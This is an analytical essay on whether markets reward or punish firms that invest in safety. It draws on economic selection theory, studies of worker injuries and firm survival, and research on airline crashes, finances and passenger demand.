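# Does Market Selection Reward or Punish Firms with Strong Safety Cultures?

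## What does it mean for a market to reward or punish safety?

Companies that run airlines, mines, chemical plants or AI systems choose how much to spend on preventing accidents, and some spend much more than their rivals. Spending more can help a firm last and grow, or it can drive customers to cheaper, less careful competitors. The outcome depends on market selection, the process by which some firms grow and others shrink or close. The surviving firms' practices spread as a result, whether or not anyone chose them to help the firm survive. The question now also applies to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. A serious accident there could mostly harm people who never dealt with the company.

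### Selection without intention

Around 1950, most economists assumed that firms maximise profit, and critics objected that nobody running a firm knows enough to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, accepted this objection but argued that economists could still predict a good deal, because firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. He asked readers to imagine thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might praise their foresight. If the petrol stations were on another road, a different group would keep moving and seem wise.

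Managers who cannot work out the best policy imitate what successful firms seem to have in common, so a habit can spread through an industry without anyone checking that it caused their success. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, used a similar argument to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. He argued that a business that happens to behave profitably gains the resources to expand, while one that doesn't loses resources and survives only if outsiders keep adding money.

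By this argument, selection may favour either safety or carelessness, depending on who pays for accidents. Alchian's standard is also relative, because a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, even if they all perform poorly. If every firm in an industry neglects safety, there is no careful firm for selection to favour. A careful firm with no lower-cost rival can bear its extra costs for a long time.

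Later theorists found a looser link between profit and survival than Friedman supposed. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) describe two ways losses could remove a firm from the market. The firm could use up its retained earnings, or investors could stop supplying capital. Neither reliably selects for profit. In a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner, which Blume and Easley summarise, a firm that maximises expected profit for its owners pays out everything above a fixed reserve, so a long enough run of losses bankrupts it. The policy that earns owners the most on average therefore doesn't give the firm the best odds of survival. Investors with mistaken expectations can also keep an unprofitable firm going. In earlier work, Blume and Easley found that inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones because prices shift as firms grow and shrink.

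So it matters which reward one has in mind. A firm may survive, grow or win market share, or have a low cost of capital (the return that lenders and shareholders demand for their money). An accident can affect some of these and not others. A large company may never be near closing but still lose customers for a year and pay more on its bonds. Closure is also hard to interpret because a firm that a bigger rival buys at a high price disappears from the records just as a bankrupt one does.

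### What safety culture is, and what researchers count instead

The term "safety culture" comes from the review of the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident by INSAG, the expert group that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. INSAG's *Safety Culture* (1991), published by the agency, defines it as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals which ensure that nuclear safety issues take priority and "receive the attention warranted by their significance". According to the report, an operator's safety policy should put safety above production and project schedules when they conflict. Outside nuclear power, the term likewise refers to the shared habits and priorities that determine whether an organisation puts safety first when it conflicts with cost or speed.

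The group saw a problem with its own definition, because attitudes are intangible and it expected every organisation to respond, "But this is what we do already". So it looked for tangible signs such as staffing, training, audits and the way managers hand out rewards and sanctions.

Most researchers who want to measure culture directly give employees a questionnaire. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, analyzed 2,876 responses from 63 nuclear sites, which covered 97% of the nuclear plants in the United States. Sites with better scores tended to have fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns and fewer of certain inspection findings. The significant correlations were modest, from −0.26 to −0.45, so the survey accounted for between 7% and 21% of the variation in those measures. Questions about personal responsibility were the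 least informative, because nearly everybody agreed strongly that they were responsible for safety. *Development of a New Index to Assessing the Safety Culture*, which proposes audits in place of surveys, cites earlier doubts that questionnaires can fully reveal a company's culture.

A survey of this sort needs the cooperation of a whole industry, and studying selection would mean repeating it for decades, including at the firms that later failed. Accident records and company accounts already exist, so most of the evidence on markets and safety concerns accidents or safety investment, meaning the money, time or sales that a firm gives up to make accidents rarer or milder. Neither is the same as culture. A firm may spend heavily because it has just had a disaster, and accident counts depend on who reports them. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) cites a US government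 audit which suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or the loss of a bonus. A company where people feel free to report an injury can therefore look more dangerous in its accident records than one where they don't.

### Whose harm reaches the accounts

The private loss from an accident is the part of the harm that the firm pays for, through property damage, lost sales, fines, compensation or higher insurance premiums. The external harm is the part that falls on others and is never charged to the firm. The two can differ greatly in size.

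Whether a market rewards or punishes safety depends largely on who gets hurt. When a worker is injured, the firm bears part of the cost within months through absence, compensation claims and hiring a replacement, because it already pays, trains and usually insures its workers. If the job is known to be dangerous, the firm may also have to offer higher wages to fill it. Customers can penalize a firm sharply by buying elsewhere, but only if they can tell a dangerous product from a safe one and have an alternative. People who live next to a plant, or whose data is on somebody else's server, have no wage to renegotiate or purchase to withhold, so the firm bears their losses only if courts, regulators or public anger force it to.

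Suppose an accident does $5bn of harm: $200m to workers, $300m to customers and $4.5bn to neighbours. The firm pays $150m of the workers' losses, $150m of the customers' and $200m of the neighbours'. Its private loss is $500m, a tenth of the total harm, even though it pays for three-quarters of its workers' losses.

### When safety pays the firm

Those quantities give a simple test. A safety investment pays the firm when

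m + Δp·s·L > c

Here c is the yearly cost of the investment, Δp is the amount by which it cuts the yearly probability of an accident, L is the total harm the accident would do, and s is the share of that harm the firm bears. Finally, m is any gain that does not depend on whether an accident happens, such as higher productivity, extra sales, or the higher price that buyers may pay a firm they trust.

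Suppose that, for the $5bn accident, m is zero and an investment of $10m a year cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.2%. This reduction of 0.8 percentage points avoids $40m of expected harm to society each year. The firm bears only 10% of the harm, so it avoids $4m and loses $6m a year by investing. It would break even if s rose to 25%, since a quarter of $40m is $10m, or if s stayed at 10% and m rose to $6m.

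With s at 10%, any programme that achieves this cut in risk for between $4m and $40m a year is worthwhile for society but loses money for the firm that adopts it. A rival that skips the programme can spend the difference on lower prices or expansion.

In some industries m is clearly not zero. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly sells no electricity, and Morrow and colleagues found that nuclear sites with better culture scores in 2010 lost less output to unplanned events in 2011 (a correlation of −0.31). The correlation within 2010 was only −0.11 and not statistically significant, so this evidence is suggestive and doesn't measure m. It does illustrate how the habits that prevent accidents can also keep a plant running. Where safety means slower work or a later launch, m can be negative.

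### The problem of time

The condition compares averages, but each firm has only one history. A careless firm with a 1% yearly risk of an accident has a 90% chance of going ten years without one (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904), compared with 98% for the careful firm.

If a careful firm and a careless firm operate side by side for a decade, neither has an accident in about 89% of cases, and the careless firm finishes $100m richer because it saved $10m a year. In about 9% of cases, only the careless firm has an accident. In nearly 2%, only the careful firm does, and an onlooker would wrongly conclude that carelessness is safer.

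These odds don't depend on s. If the firm had to pay for all of the harm, the investment would be worth $30m a year on average after costs, yet the careless firm would still be ahead after most decades. By then its managers would have been promoted and its competitors would have studied its lean budgets. Alchian expected something like this in general, writing that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky" instead of the careful. A market can thus punish safety for years in an industry where safety pays on average, until an accident costs the careless firm more than it saved.

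Firms learn what carelessness costs them sooner when accidents are small and frequent than when they are large and rare. If several people are injured in a warehouse every month, its managers and insurers learn within the year how much those injuries cost.

### Three ways to look for an effect, and how each can mislead

Survival regressions record how safe a set of firms were at the start, then estimate whether the safer ones were more likely to be in business some years later, holding size, age and industry constant. This method comes closest to observing selection itself, but its results can mislead if the sample includes only firms that lasted long enough to be studied, a problem known as survivorship bias. Friedman compared testing economic theory by asking businessmen about their decisions to asking octogenarians the secret of long life. The comparison applies here too, because people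 who did the same things and died at fifty can't be asked. Alchian made a related point about luck, using a calculation by the mathematician Émile Borel. If two million Parisians paired off to toss coins, and each pair played until the scores were level again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years of eight-hour days. Some firms could likewise last a long time by chance, so their survival proves little unless we know how many firms started.

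Event studies measure how far a share price moves around a piece of news, beyond what the wider market explains. If a company's shares usually move in step with the market, and they fall 6% after an explosion on a day when the market falls 1%, analysts attribute the other 5% to the explosion. For a company worth $20bn, that is a loss of $1bn, which is roughly investors' estimate of s·L, the private loss in the condition above. Dividing it by the total harm gives a rough value for s. The estimate is quick to produce and hard to fake. But investors may be wrong in the first days, other news can arrive in the same week, and the method covers only firms with traded shares. It also reveals little about successful safety programmes, because a prevented accident produces no news to study.

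Regressions of accidents on finances test whether a firm's profits, debt or cash in one year predict its accidents in the next. They help check for reverse causation, since safe firms may be profitable because safety pays, or they may be safe because profitable firms can afford it. For example, a failing company that cuts maintenance in its last two years will show up in a survival regression as a careless firm that failed, even though carelessness didn't cause the failure.

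Research on injuries can easily confuse cause and effect. Many studies that claimed to show the effect of "safety climate" (employees' perceptions of safety policies and practices) on injuries had counted injuries that happened before the survey. Beus and colleagues separated these studies from those that counted later injuries in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. When climate was measured across a whole group or organisation, past injuries predicted climate better than climate predicted later injuries. People who have watched colleagues get hurt conclude that their employer doesn't care much about safety. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke had found the stronger link in the other direction, but it mixed individual perceptions with those of whole groups, so the result from Beus and colleagues, who separated them, seems the better guide. Perceived management commitment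 to safety was still the most robust predictor of injuries among the aspects of climate that Beus and colleagues examined.

Disasters are also rare. Ten careless firms, each with a 1% yearly risk, have a 37% chance of getting through a decade without a single accident, and few industries with disasters on this scale have many more firms than that. Waiting longer helps less than one would hope. Beus and colleagues note that a period without injuries may mean that a workplace is safe or only that the period was too short. But they also found that the link between safety climate and injuries weakened as injuries were counted over longer periods, plausibly because management, equipment and the climate itself had changed in the meantime.

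Researchers therefore study lesser events that happen often enough to count, as Morrow and colleagues did with unplanned shutdowns and inspection findings. The most common of these events are worker injuries, with more than four million recorded in the United States in 2007. Injuries are a doubtful proxy for catastrophe, because a firm that is good at preventing falls from ladders can still be poor at preventing a meltdown. At the 63 nuclear sites, the rate of ordinary workplace accidents was the only measure with no significant correlation with the overall culture score in either year.

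## Do firms that keep workers safe survive longer?

Markets should be most likely to reward safety when it prevents ordinary workplace injuries, which happen often and start costing the employer money within months. Nearly every firm has workers who could get hurt, so researchers can also study thousands of firms instead of a few dozen.

Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020), in *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, tested whether safe employers last longer. They linked employment and injury records for more than 100,000 organisations in the US state of Oregon between 1989 and 2014. Organisations with injury claims survived up to 56% longer than those without. Most of the team had expected safe workplaces to help firms survive by attracting and keeping good staff, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival,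 study finds*, a summary from one author's university.

### The Oregon result in detail

The researchers counted an organisation as surviving if it kept operating, even under new owners, so a profitable sale didn't count as a failure. They measured safety using claims for disabling injuries under workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injured employees' medical costs and part of their lost wages. An injury is disabling if it keeps the worker off work for at least three days or seems likely to leave a permanent disability. Counting only these serious injuries made it less likely that under-reporting explained the result.

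The 56% figure is the top of a range, and the effect was strongest among larger, older organisations. Among organisations with more than 100 employees, those with claims were more likely to survive than similar-sized ones without, until claim costs reached just over $9m a quarter. Organisations with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims. High claim costs were more likely to harm the survival of young, small or fast-growing organisations. Rosbach points out in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* that these firms have a stronger incentive to protect their workers but probably less money to do so.

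Hardly any employer will reach the $9m turning point. A firm with 100 workers would need $90,000 of claims per worker every quarter. The figure probably reflects the shape of a fitted curve, and it is weak evidence of what happens to real firms with claims that large.

Anthony Veltri, a co-author of the study, offered an explanation in *New Research Suggests Safe Work Protocols Can Increase the Likelihood the Business will Fail*, a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. He argued that when a firm takes on more work and leaves less slack, both productivity and the chance of an accident rise. A firm that accepts the accidents keeps the extra output and avoids the cost of prevention. According to the release, the same conduct could still hurt the firm over a longer period, as claims become more frequent and severe and the workforce loses skills.

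### What an empty claims record shows

The comparison treats an organisation without disabling claims as safe. But a small firm's lack of claims mostly reflects how few people work there. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found about four injuries a year per 100 employees at workplaces belonging to US listed companies, slightly under a third of which led to days off work. At that rate, a firm with ten workers would expect one such injury every eight years or so, and would have an 88% chance of having none in a given year, even if its managers paid little attention to safety.

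Disabling claims are rare in Oregon too. Claims Journal's *Oregon Workers' Compensation Claims Down in Decade* (2012) reports 18,691 accepted claims for 2011, down from 35,857 in 1990, although the workforce had grown by 30%. At most 18,691 employers, therefore, had an accepted claim in 2011.

The second problem is that a firm that lasts longer has more chances to record an injury. Suppose two equally safe firms have ten workers each, and one closes after two years and the other after twenty. At the rate above, the first has a 23% chance of ever recording an injury with days off and the second has a 93% chance. If we sorted firms by whether they had ever had a claim, we would find that those with claims lived longer, even if injuries had no effect on survival. The Oregon team reported claim costs by the quarter, which suggests that they compared organisations period by period and so avoided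 the crudest form of this error.

The team also controlled for industry, calendar time, growth, turnover and output per worker, though they had to use proxies for some of these. These controls help, but they may not fully capture how busy a firm is. When a factory has a full order book, it runs longer shifts and more of its workers get hurt, but it is in little danger of closing. A factory that is winding down has idle machines and few injuries. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that higher commodity prices raised injury rates in US metal mines. Strong demand could therefore increase both a firm's claims and its chance of survival.

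Large organisations offer a better test, because luck alone seldom explains a year without injuries. A firm with 200 workers and the average injury rate above would have only about a 7% chance of having no injuries in a year. The Oregon effect was strongest among large employers, which is some evidence that it doesn't come only from tiny firms with nothing to report. But a large organisation with no claims may also be unusual in other ways, such as employing mostly office staff in an industry where its rivals run workshops.

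The data could not show why organisations with claims lasted longer. The data also covered injuries rather than safety spending, and a firm with claims may have spent more on prevention than a firm without them. Fisher College of Business goes too far when it says the study refutes the idea that better safety generally improves profits, because profit and survival are different. The result makes it hard to believe that ordinary injuries often put large employers out of business, but it is weaker evidence that neglecting safety helps them last.

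A later and much smaller study, *Linking occupational accidents and construction firm survival* (2023), suggests the opposite. It compares accident reports with the survival of 344 construction firms in Majorca between 2004 and 2010, and concludes that controlling accidents may be a key factor in the industry's competitiveness and growth. The study covers only one industry on one island, in a period that includes the collapse of Spain's building boom, so it can't establish what happens across a whole economy.

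### Random inspections in California

Safe and unsafe firms may differ in other ways that affect survival, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of safety. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, came closer to isolating it by studying firms that a regulator had pushed to become safer. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. The researchers compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar uninspected firms. All had a single site and at least ten employees.

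The injury data came from workers' compensation records instead of the logs that employers keep for inspectors. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and demand better ones, so an inspection can appear to cause injuries when the firm has only started recording more of them.

Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The improvement seemed to last at least five years. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others. Employment grew 2.7% more at inspected firms (95% confidence interval −0.5% to 5.8%), payroll 0.5% more (−2% to 3%) and sales 0.2% more (−8.4% to 8.8%). None of these differences was statistically significant.

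The survival result is based on few closures, roughly 18 in one group and 23 in the other. A simple calculation from those counts gives a 95% interval for the difference from about 4 percentage points fewer closures to nearly 2 points more. The study therefore rules out a large increase in closures but not a modest one. The interval for sales also includes a loss that many owners would notice.

The US Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence only moderate, although Levine called the random selection a "gold standard". The researchers didn't know the full pool Cal/OSHA had drawn from, so they had to build their own comparison group, and inspectors had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. Still, the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, and the fall in injuries is hard to explain if inspections did nothing.

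The inspected firms saved money on injuries, but how much is uncertain. Their workers' compensation costs averaged $25,253 a year, so a 26% cut saved about $6,600 a year, or $33,000 over five years. Levine's larger estimate of $98,000 to $197,000 adds indirect costs such as lost production, based on a survey in which executives guessed that each dollar of direct cost brings another two to five. Nobody measured what the firms spent on the improvements, so the return is unknown, although very expensive changes would probably have hurt jobs or sales more visibly.

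### How both findings can hold

The two studies are less comparable than their main findings suggest because their samples overlap only partly. The Californian firms averaged 34 employees, close to the size at which the Oregon study found little or no benefit from having claims. California's sample of single-site firms also included few large, old organisations like those that drove the Oregon result.

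The studies also compared different levels of safety. Cal/OSHA's inspectors made a typical firm somewhat safer, and the first improvements may be cheap ones that its managers had overlooked. The Oregon study compared organisations with and without claims. A firm may gain by fixing a broken machine guard but lose by trying to prevent every injury.

Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, formalizes this argument and tests it on US Census data. In his model, removing a hazard costs the firm money but also benefits it, mainly through fewer absences and compensation claims. Managers sometimes misjudge these costs and benefits, so some profitable repairs remain undone until an inspector insists on them. If managers knew both exactly, they would already have made every profitable repair, and an inspector could only force them into changes that lose money.

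Watson's examples are two chemicals common on building sites, lead and methylene chloride. Employers can usually protect workers from lead by washing contaminated clothes, which costs little and prevents serious illness. Protecting them from methylene chloride takes expensive ventilation and monitoring to prevent a serious but rare harm. The average fine per worker is $12 for a lead violation and $6,500 for a methylene chloride violation. Watson therefore uses the size of the fine as a rough guide to whether fixing the violation was likely to pay for itself.

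Watson compared fined plants with similar ones that inspectors had visited but not fined. After fines below $100 per worker, employment rose by about 5% and the chance of closure fell by about half, from a base of roughly 1%. After higher fines, employment fell by about 1% and the chance of closure rose by 70%. The fines themselves are probably too small to explain this, since the average was about $5,000 and even large ones were around $15,000. Plants with high fines also had to pay new staff 4.4% more, which he attributes to a damaged reputation among job seekers. So the extra closures may partly reflect what workers learned about the plants, as well as the cost of making them safer.

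This evidence fits the condition for a safety investment to be profitable for the firm, since the employer's share of the harm matters most when a repair is expensive. Legal limits on compensation reduce that share. Watson finds that as hazards become more serious, the benefit to society of removing them keeps rising after the benefit to the employer has levelled off.

### Pressure from investors and lenders

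Even a repair that would pay for itself has to compete for money with a firm's other needs that quarter. The accounting professors Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel studied how this affects injuries at listed companies and summarised the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). They looked for companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, because those companies had probably strained to do so. Even a narrow miss can sharply lower a company's share price, as when eBay's shares fell 22% after it missed a 2004 forecast by one cent.

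Injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that beat their earnings forecasts by no more than two cents a share, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The sample covered 868 firms from 2002 to 2011. The median rate at the firms that narrowly beat their forecasts was 4.24 injuries per 100 workers, compared with 3.69 at the rest. Injuries were higher where these companies had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and where output per worker had risen. Managers seem to have hit their targets partly by spending less on safety and partly by making people work faster or longer.

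The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raised compensation costs more, and at firms that depended on government contracts, which can exclude bidders with poor safety records. All three conditions make the cost of an injury harder for managers to ignore. Caskey and Ozel think that cost is usually easy to overlook because it comes late and indirectly, for instance when a company struggles to recruit.

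Cohn and Wardlaw found that debt has a similar effect. In their data from 2002 to 2009, a one-standard-deviation increase in a company's debt relative to its assets was followed by 5.6% more injuries the next year. Future debt did not predict current injuries, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the borrowing. Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed how much cash companies had: a temporary tax cut on foreign profits, the 2008 credit crisis and swings in the oil price. Each time, injuries rose when cash became scarcer or fell when it became more plentiful. Two of these events were weaker tests, because the companies hit hardest by the credit crisis already differed from the others and the oil comparison involved only 19 affected firms. But a single hidden cause would have had to produce the same pattern in all three events.

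*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety worsened after companies broke the financial conditions of their loans and creditors gained more power over them, apparently because creditors pushed them to cut costs. UCLA Anderson Review, however, describes a 2020 study in which safety records improved during the two years after private-equity firms bought listed companies, perhaps because the new owners wanted the companies to have clean records when they sold them.

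If failing companies cut safety before they close, firms with injuries should look more likely to fail. The Oregon team found the opposite, so this reverse causation can't explain their result. Either avoiding safety costs helped large firms, or busy, healthy firms recorded more injuries, as the mining evidence suggests.

### The case that safety pays for itself

Many people who work on safety reject the idea that it trades off against productivity. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Getting Workplace Safety Right* calls the trade-off false, drawing on a decade of studies at American and Canadian plants, some of which had exemplary records in both. *Are safety and operational effectiveness contradictory requirements* proposes that safety and production can improve each other when managers run them as one system, but conflict when separate departments manage them. In earlier work, some of the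 Oregon team had found firms that were both safe and competitive, but the team's later data suggested that such firms were not the norm.

Some of the most quoted figures for the return on safety have little evidence to support them. The return of $4.41 per dollar spent that Pierobon (2012) cites in *Safety ROI* is the average of what financial executives told telephone interviewers they believed. EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the 'Cost of Doing Business' at Some Companies?* quotes Garrett Brown, a former California inspector, who puts the return at two to three times the amount spent.

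Cohn and Wardlaw provide stronger evidence. They found that a company's market value relative to its assets was 6.1% lower for each standard deviation increase in its injury rate the year before, and they estimated the cost to the firm at about $99,000 per injury. Value had no such link with injuries in the following year, which is what one would expect if injuries lower value rather than the reverse. Bad management could still cause both, and Cohn and Wardlaw advise treating the estimate with caution. If it is roughly right, shareholders in large companies lose a good deal from injuries that don't threaten the company's survival, since a 6% fall in value seldom closes a firm.

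Managers may pass up so much money because they don't realize how much injuries cost. A study of 1,300 firms, described by Carrier Management (2022), found fewer injuries at firms that had to correct their accounts less often or forecast their earnings more accurately. Danye Wang, one of the researchers, argues that managers can see the full cost of an injury, including legal and reputational costs, when accounting is rigorous. Well-run firms may simply be good at both accounting and safety, but her explanation is consistent with Watson's finding that some firms do better after an inspector forces them to make repairs.

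Some safety measures would be unprofitable even with better accounting. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) reports that injuries fell by 20% and output per miner fell by 6% after regulators cited coal mines for "flagrant" violations, which carried penalties of up to $220,000 each. The lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries.

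## Do unsafe airlines and aircraft makers lose customers?

The injuries described so far happen to workers, most of whom can punish an employer only by leaving. Airline accidents, by contrast, kill customers, who can often book with another airline if they distrust one. Airlines cannot hide crashes. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents and publishes their causes, so passengers and investors usually learn whether the airline was to blame.

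*Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose 1987) describes groups other than passengers that have reasons to watch an airline's safety closely. Insurers base liability premiums on how risky they think the airline is, so a cut in safety spending may raise its total costs. Pilots and flight attendants spend far more time on its planes than any passenger does, and they are likely to resist such cuts or ask for higher pay. The owners risk losing an expensive aircraft as well as their reputation. These pressures should make markets more likely to reward safety in the airline industry than in others.

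### Why airlines rarely compete on safety

Economic theory suggests that rival airlines should offer different levels of safety. Savage explains in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that two airlines with identical service can compete only on price, which pushes fares down to cost. If one offers more safety at a higher fare and the other less safety at a lower fare, they attract different passengers and both can make a profit. Yet airlines rarely mention their rivals' safety records in advertisements, and similar airlines in the same region usually have statistically indistinguishable safety records.

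Savage writes an airline's expected safety cost per flight as

ESC(S) = e(S) + (1 − S)·D

Here S is the probability that a flight avoids a crash, e(S) is the cost of prevention, and D is the airline's private loss from a crash. The combined cost of prevention and expected crash losses is lowest where e′(S) = D, the point at which a little more prevention costs as much as the losses it avoids. An airline that is less safe than this wastes money and also puts off passengers, while one that is safer needs passengers who will pay for the extra safety.

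In the same model, a passenger choosing between two otherwise identical airlines prefers the safer one if

θ > (p_H − p_L) / (S_H − S_L)

where θ is the value the passenger places on avoiding a crash, p_H and p_L are the fares on the safer and less safe airlines, and S_H and S_L are their safety levels. Savage cites estimates by Arnold Barnett for 2000 to 2007, which put the risk of death per flight at about 1 in 14 million in long-industrialised countries such as Canada and Japan, and 1 in 2 million in a group that included Brazil and China. A passenger with a θ of $10m should therefore pay only about $4 more to fly with an airline from the safer group. Within each group, Barnett found no significant differences, so a traveller choosing between two Canadian airlines has no measurable extra safety to buy.

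Most passengers don't calculate like this. In a survey of 30 common risks, people rated commercial aviation the highest for dread, well above handguns and motorcycles. Many would probably pay more than $4 if they knew which airline was safer. But crashes are too rare to rank most airlines, and their causes are often so unusual that it's unclear what they imply about the airline. Service is also an unreliable guide to safety. Savage describes research finding that regional airlines with more complaints also had more safety problems, but the same researchers found no link among nine major airlines.

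In theory, if passengers could not tell airlines apart at all, every airline would cut safety to the cheapest level. Savage argues that this hasn't happened partly because passengers can recognise and avoid a "notorious" airline, though nobody seems to know how many crashes give an airline that reputation.

### What a crash costs the airline

In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared demand for US airlines after a crash with an estimate of what it would normally have been. Crashes had little or no effect on demand before 1978, when the government began to deregulate fares and routes. They found weak signs that demand responded to later crashes. Savage puts the loss at 10–15% of one month's traffic. He also cites a study of Taiwan from 1981 to 1999, where airlines lost about 22% of their monthly traffic for two and a half months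 after a crash.

Borenstein and Zimmerman also measured share prices and found that the average crash cost the airline's shareholders about 1% of their equity, or $4.5m, according to a literature review in Stamolampros (2022), *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, compare that figure with roughly $40m in lost sales for an average-sized jet airline. The gap is surprising because a flight costs nearly as much to run half-empty as full, so most of the lost sales should come out of profit. The share price figure may be lower because it includes crashes from before deregulation, when passengers barely reacted. The true loss of demand may also have been smaller than $40m, since the evidence for it was weak.

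For a crash that kills 100 people, $4.5m is $45,000 per death. This understates what the airline pays for accidents, because insurers cover most of the direct costs of a crash and the airline has already paid for that cover through its premiums. The fall in its share price mainly reflects losses it couldn't insure and any expected rise in premiums. Airlines can't insure against losing customers, so Borenstein and Zimmerman treated demand as the main test of whether the market disciplines unsafe airlines. They found the penalty quite small compared with the total harm.

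Investors seem to care whether the airline was at fault for a crash. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found a significant fall in share prices only after crashes blamed on the airline. Stamolampros puts that fall at about 2.5% of the airline's equity, which is only $25m for an airline worth $1bn. Mitchell and Maloney attributed part of the fall to higher insurance premiums and the rest to damage to the airline's brand name. Public fear and the loss of an aircraft would hurt a blameless airline too, so the difference suggests that investors expect insurers and passengers to draw conclusions about how the airline is run.

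Passengers who avoid an airline after a crash don't necessarily switch to a safer one. In a 1998 event study, Bosch, Eckard and Singal found share price movements consistent with passengers moving to rivals. In Taiwan, however, demand for other airlines also fell temporarily, by about 5%. When a competitor's crash makes people afraid of flying in general, even careful airlines lose business.

Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, doubt that share prices encourage safety at all. They found large price movements after accidents but attributed them to short-term trading by investors. If they are right, even a sharp fall may give managers little reason to change how they run the airline.

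Aircraft makers can lose more than airlines. Stamolampros cites a study of 76 fatal US accidents between 1966 and 1981, which found that the manufacturer lost 3.7% of its equity value, or about $21m, when it was liable. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, its maker, McDonnell Douglas, lost an estimated $200m in market value. But another study found that airlines flying the DC-10 gained market share after the crash, so passengers did not noticeably avoid the plane.

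### Do weak airlines become unsafe?

Worker injuries rose when companies ran short of cash, and a struggling airline may likewise cut maintenance and training. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this using data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She modelled the expected number of accidents as

E(n) = D·exp(Xβ)

where D is now the number of departures, in thousands, and X contains the previous year's operating margin, along with conditions such as average flight length and the year. The operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs. Using the previous year's margin ensured that the cost of an accident couldn't reduce the profit being used to predict it.

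Airlines with a margin 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher had 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The result was significant only at the 10% level. When Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, the effect was larger and more precisely estimated, which makes it less likely that the link exists only because some airlines have managers who are good at both safety and making money.

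The link was strongest among smaller airlines and absent among the largest. Rose found the same difference in reports of incidents, which are hazardous events that don't result in an accident. Among small airlines, a margin one percentage point higher was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents. She suggests the largest airlines may differ because they can raise money more easily, or because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US safety regulator, supervises them more tightly.

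An airline's profit in a single year can come from either a healthy business or a cut in maintenance. Savage describes a study of 120 Canadian airlines from 1976 to 1987 in which smaller airlines with higher margins had more accidents. Those that spent more on maintenance had fewer, so some may have raised their margins by neglecting it. Airlines whose debts exceeded their assets had worse safety records than those with positive equity.

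Madsen (2013) offered a possible explanation for these mixed results, based on 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU, his university, accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target, which Madsen based on its recent performance. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that profits differed from the target in either direction. The sample contained 915 accidents, some as minor as a baggage cart hitting a plane, and a second test using 5,829 incidents gave a similar result. Madsen thinks people take risks to reach a goal without necessarily realising it. This resembles the higher injury rates at companies that narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, although Madsen also found more accidents among airlines that just missed their targets.

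To examine causation, Stamolampros studied financial pressures that no single airline controls. In monthly US data, accidents and incidents rose with fuel prices, short-term interest rates and stock market volatility. An airline's crash can't plausibly raise the price of oil, so reverse causation is unlikely to explain the link with fuel prices. Stamolampros then tested whether financial pressure affected safety through managers' decisions, as indicated by safety violations, or through stress among staff, as indicated by employees' online reviews. The evidence favoured managers' decisions, though both measures are crude.

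International evidence is broader but less certain. Khadivar, Murphy and Walker (2024), in *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives*, report that profitable airlines had fewer accidents in a sample of 372 airlines from 70 countries between 1990 and 2016. Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker (2025), in *Flying safe*, studied airline governance in a sample of the same size and period. Airlines had more accidents when their directors had fewer qualifications or sat on more outside boards. Higher profit margins were associated with fewer accidents in a model with only financial measures, but the association was no longer statistically significant when the model also included governance measures.

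That doesn't mean governance matters more than money. Only 107 airlines had governance data, and the combined model uses 489 observations, down from 2,350. It has 25 explanatory variables, while fewer than 100 airline-years in the governance data included an accident, so some of its results could easily be chance. Khadivar and colleagues also found fewer accidents in countries with a stronger rule of law. But they took each country's score from a single 1998 source, so it never changes. They say their model removes all fixed differences between airlines, and such a model shouldn't be able to estimate the effect of a constant score.

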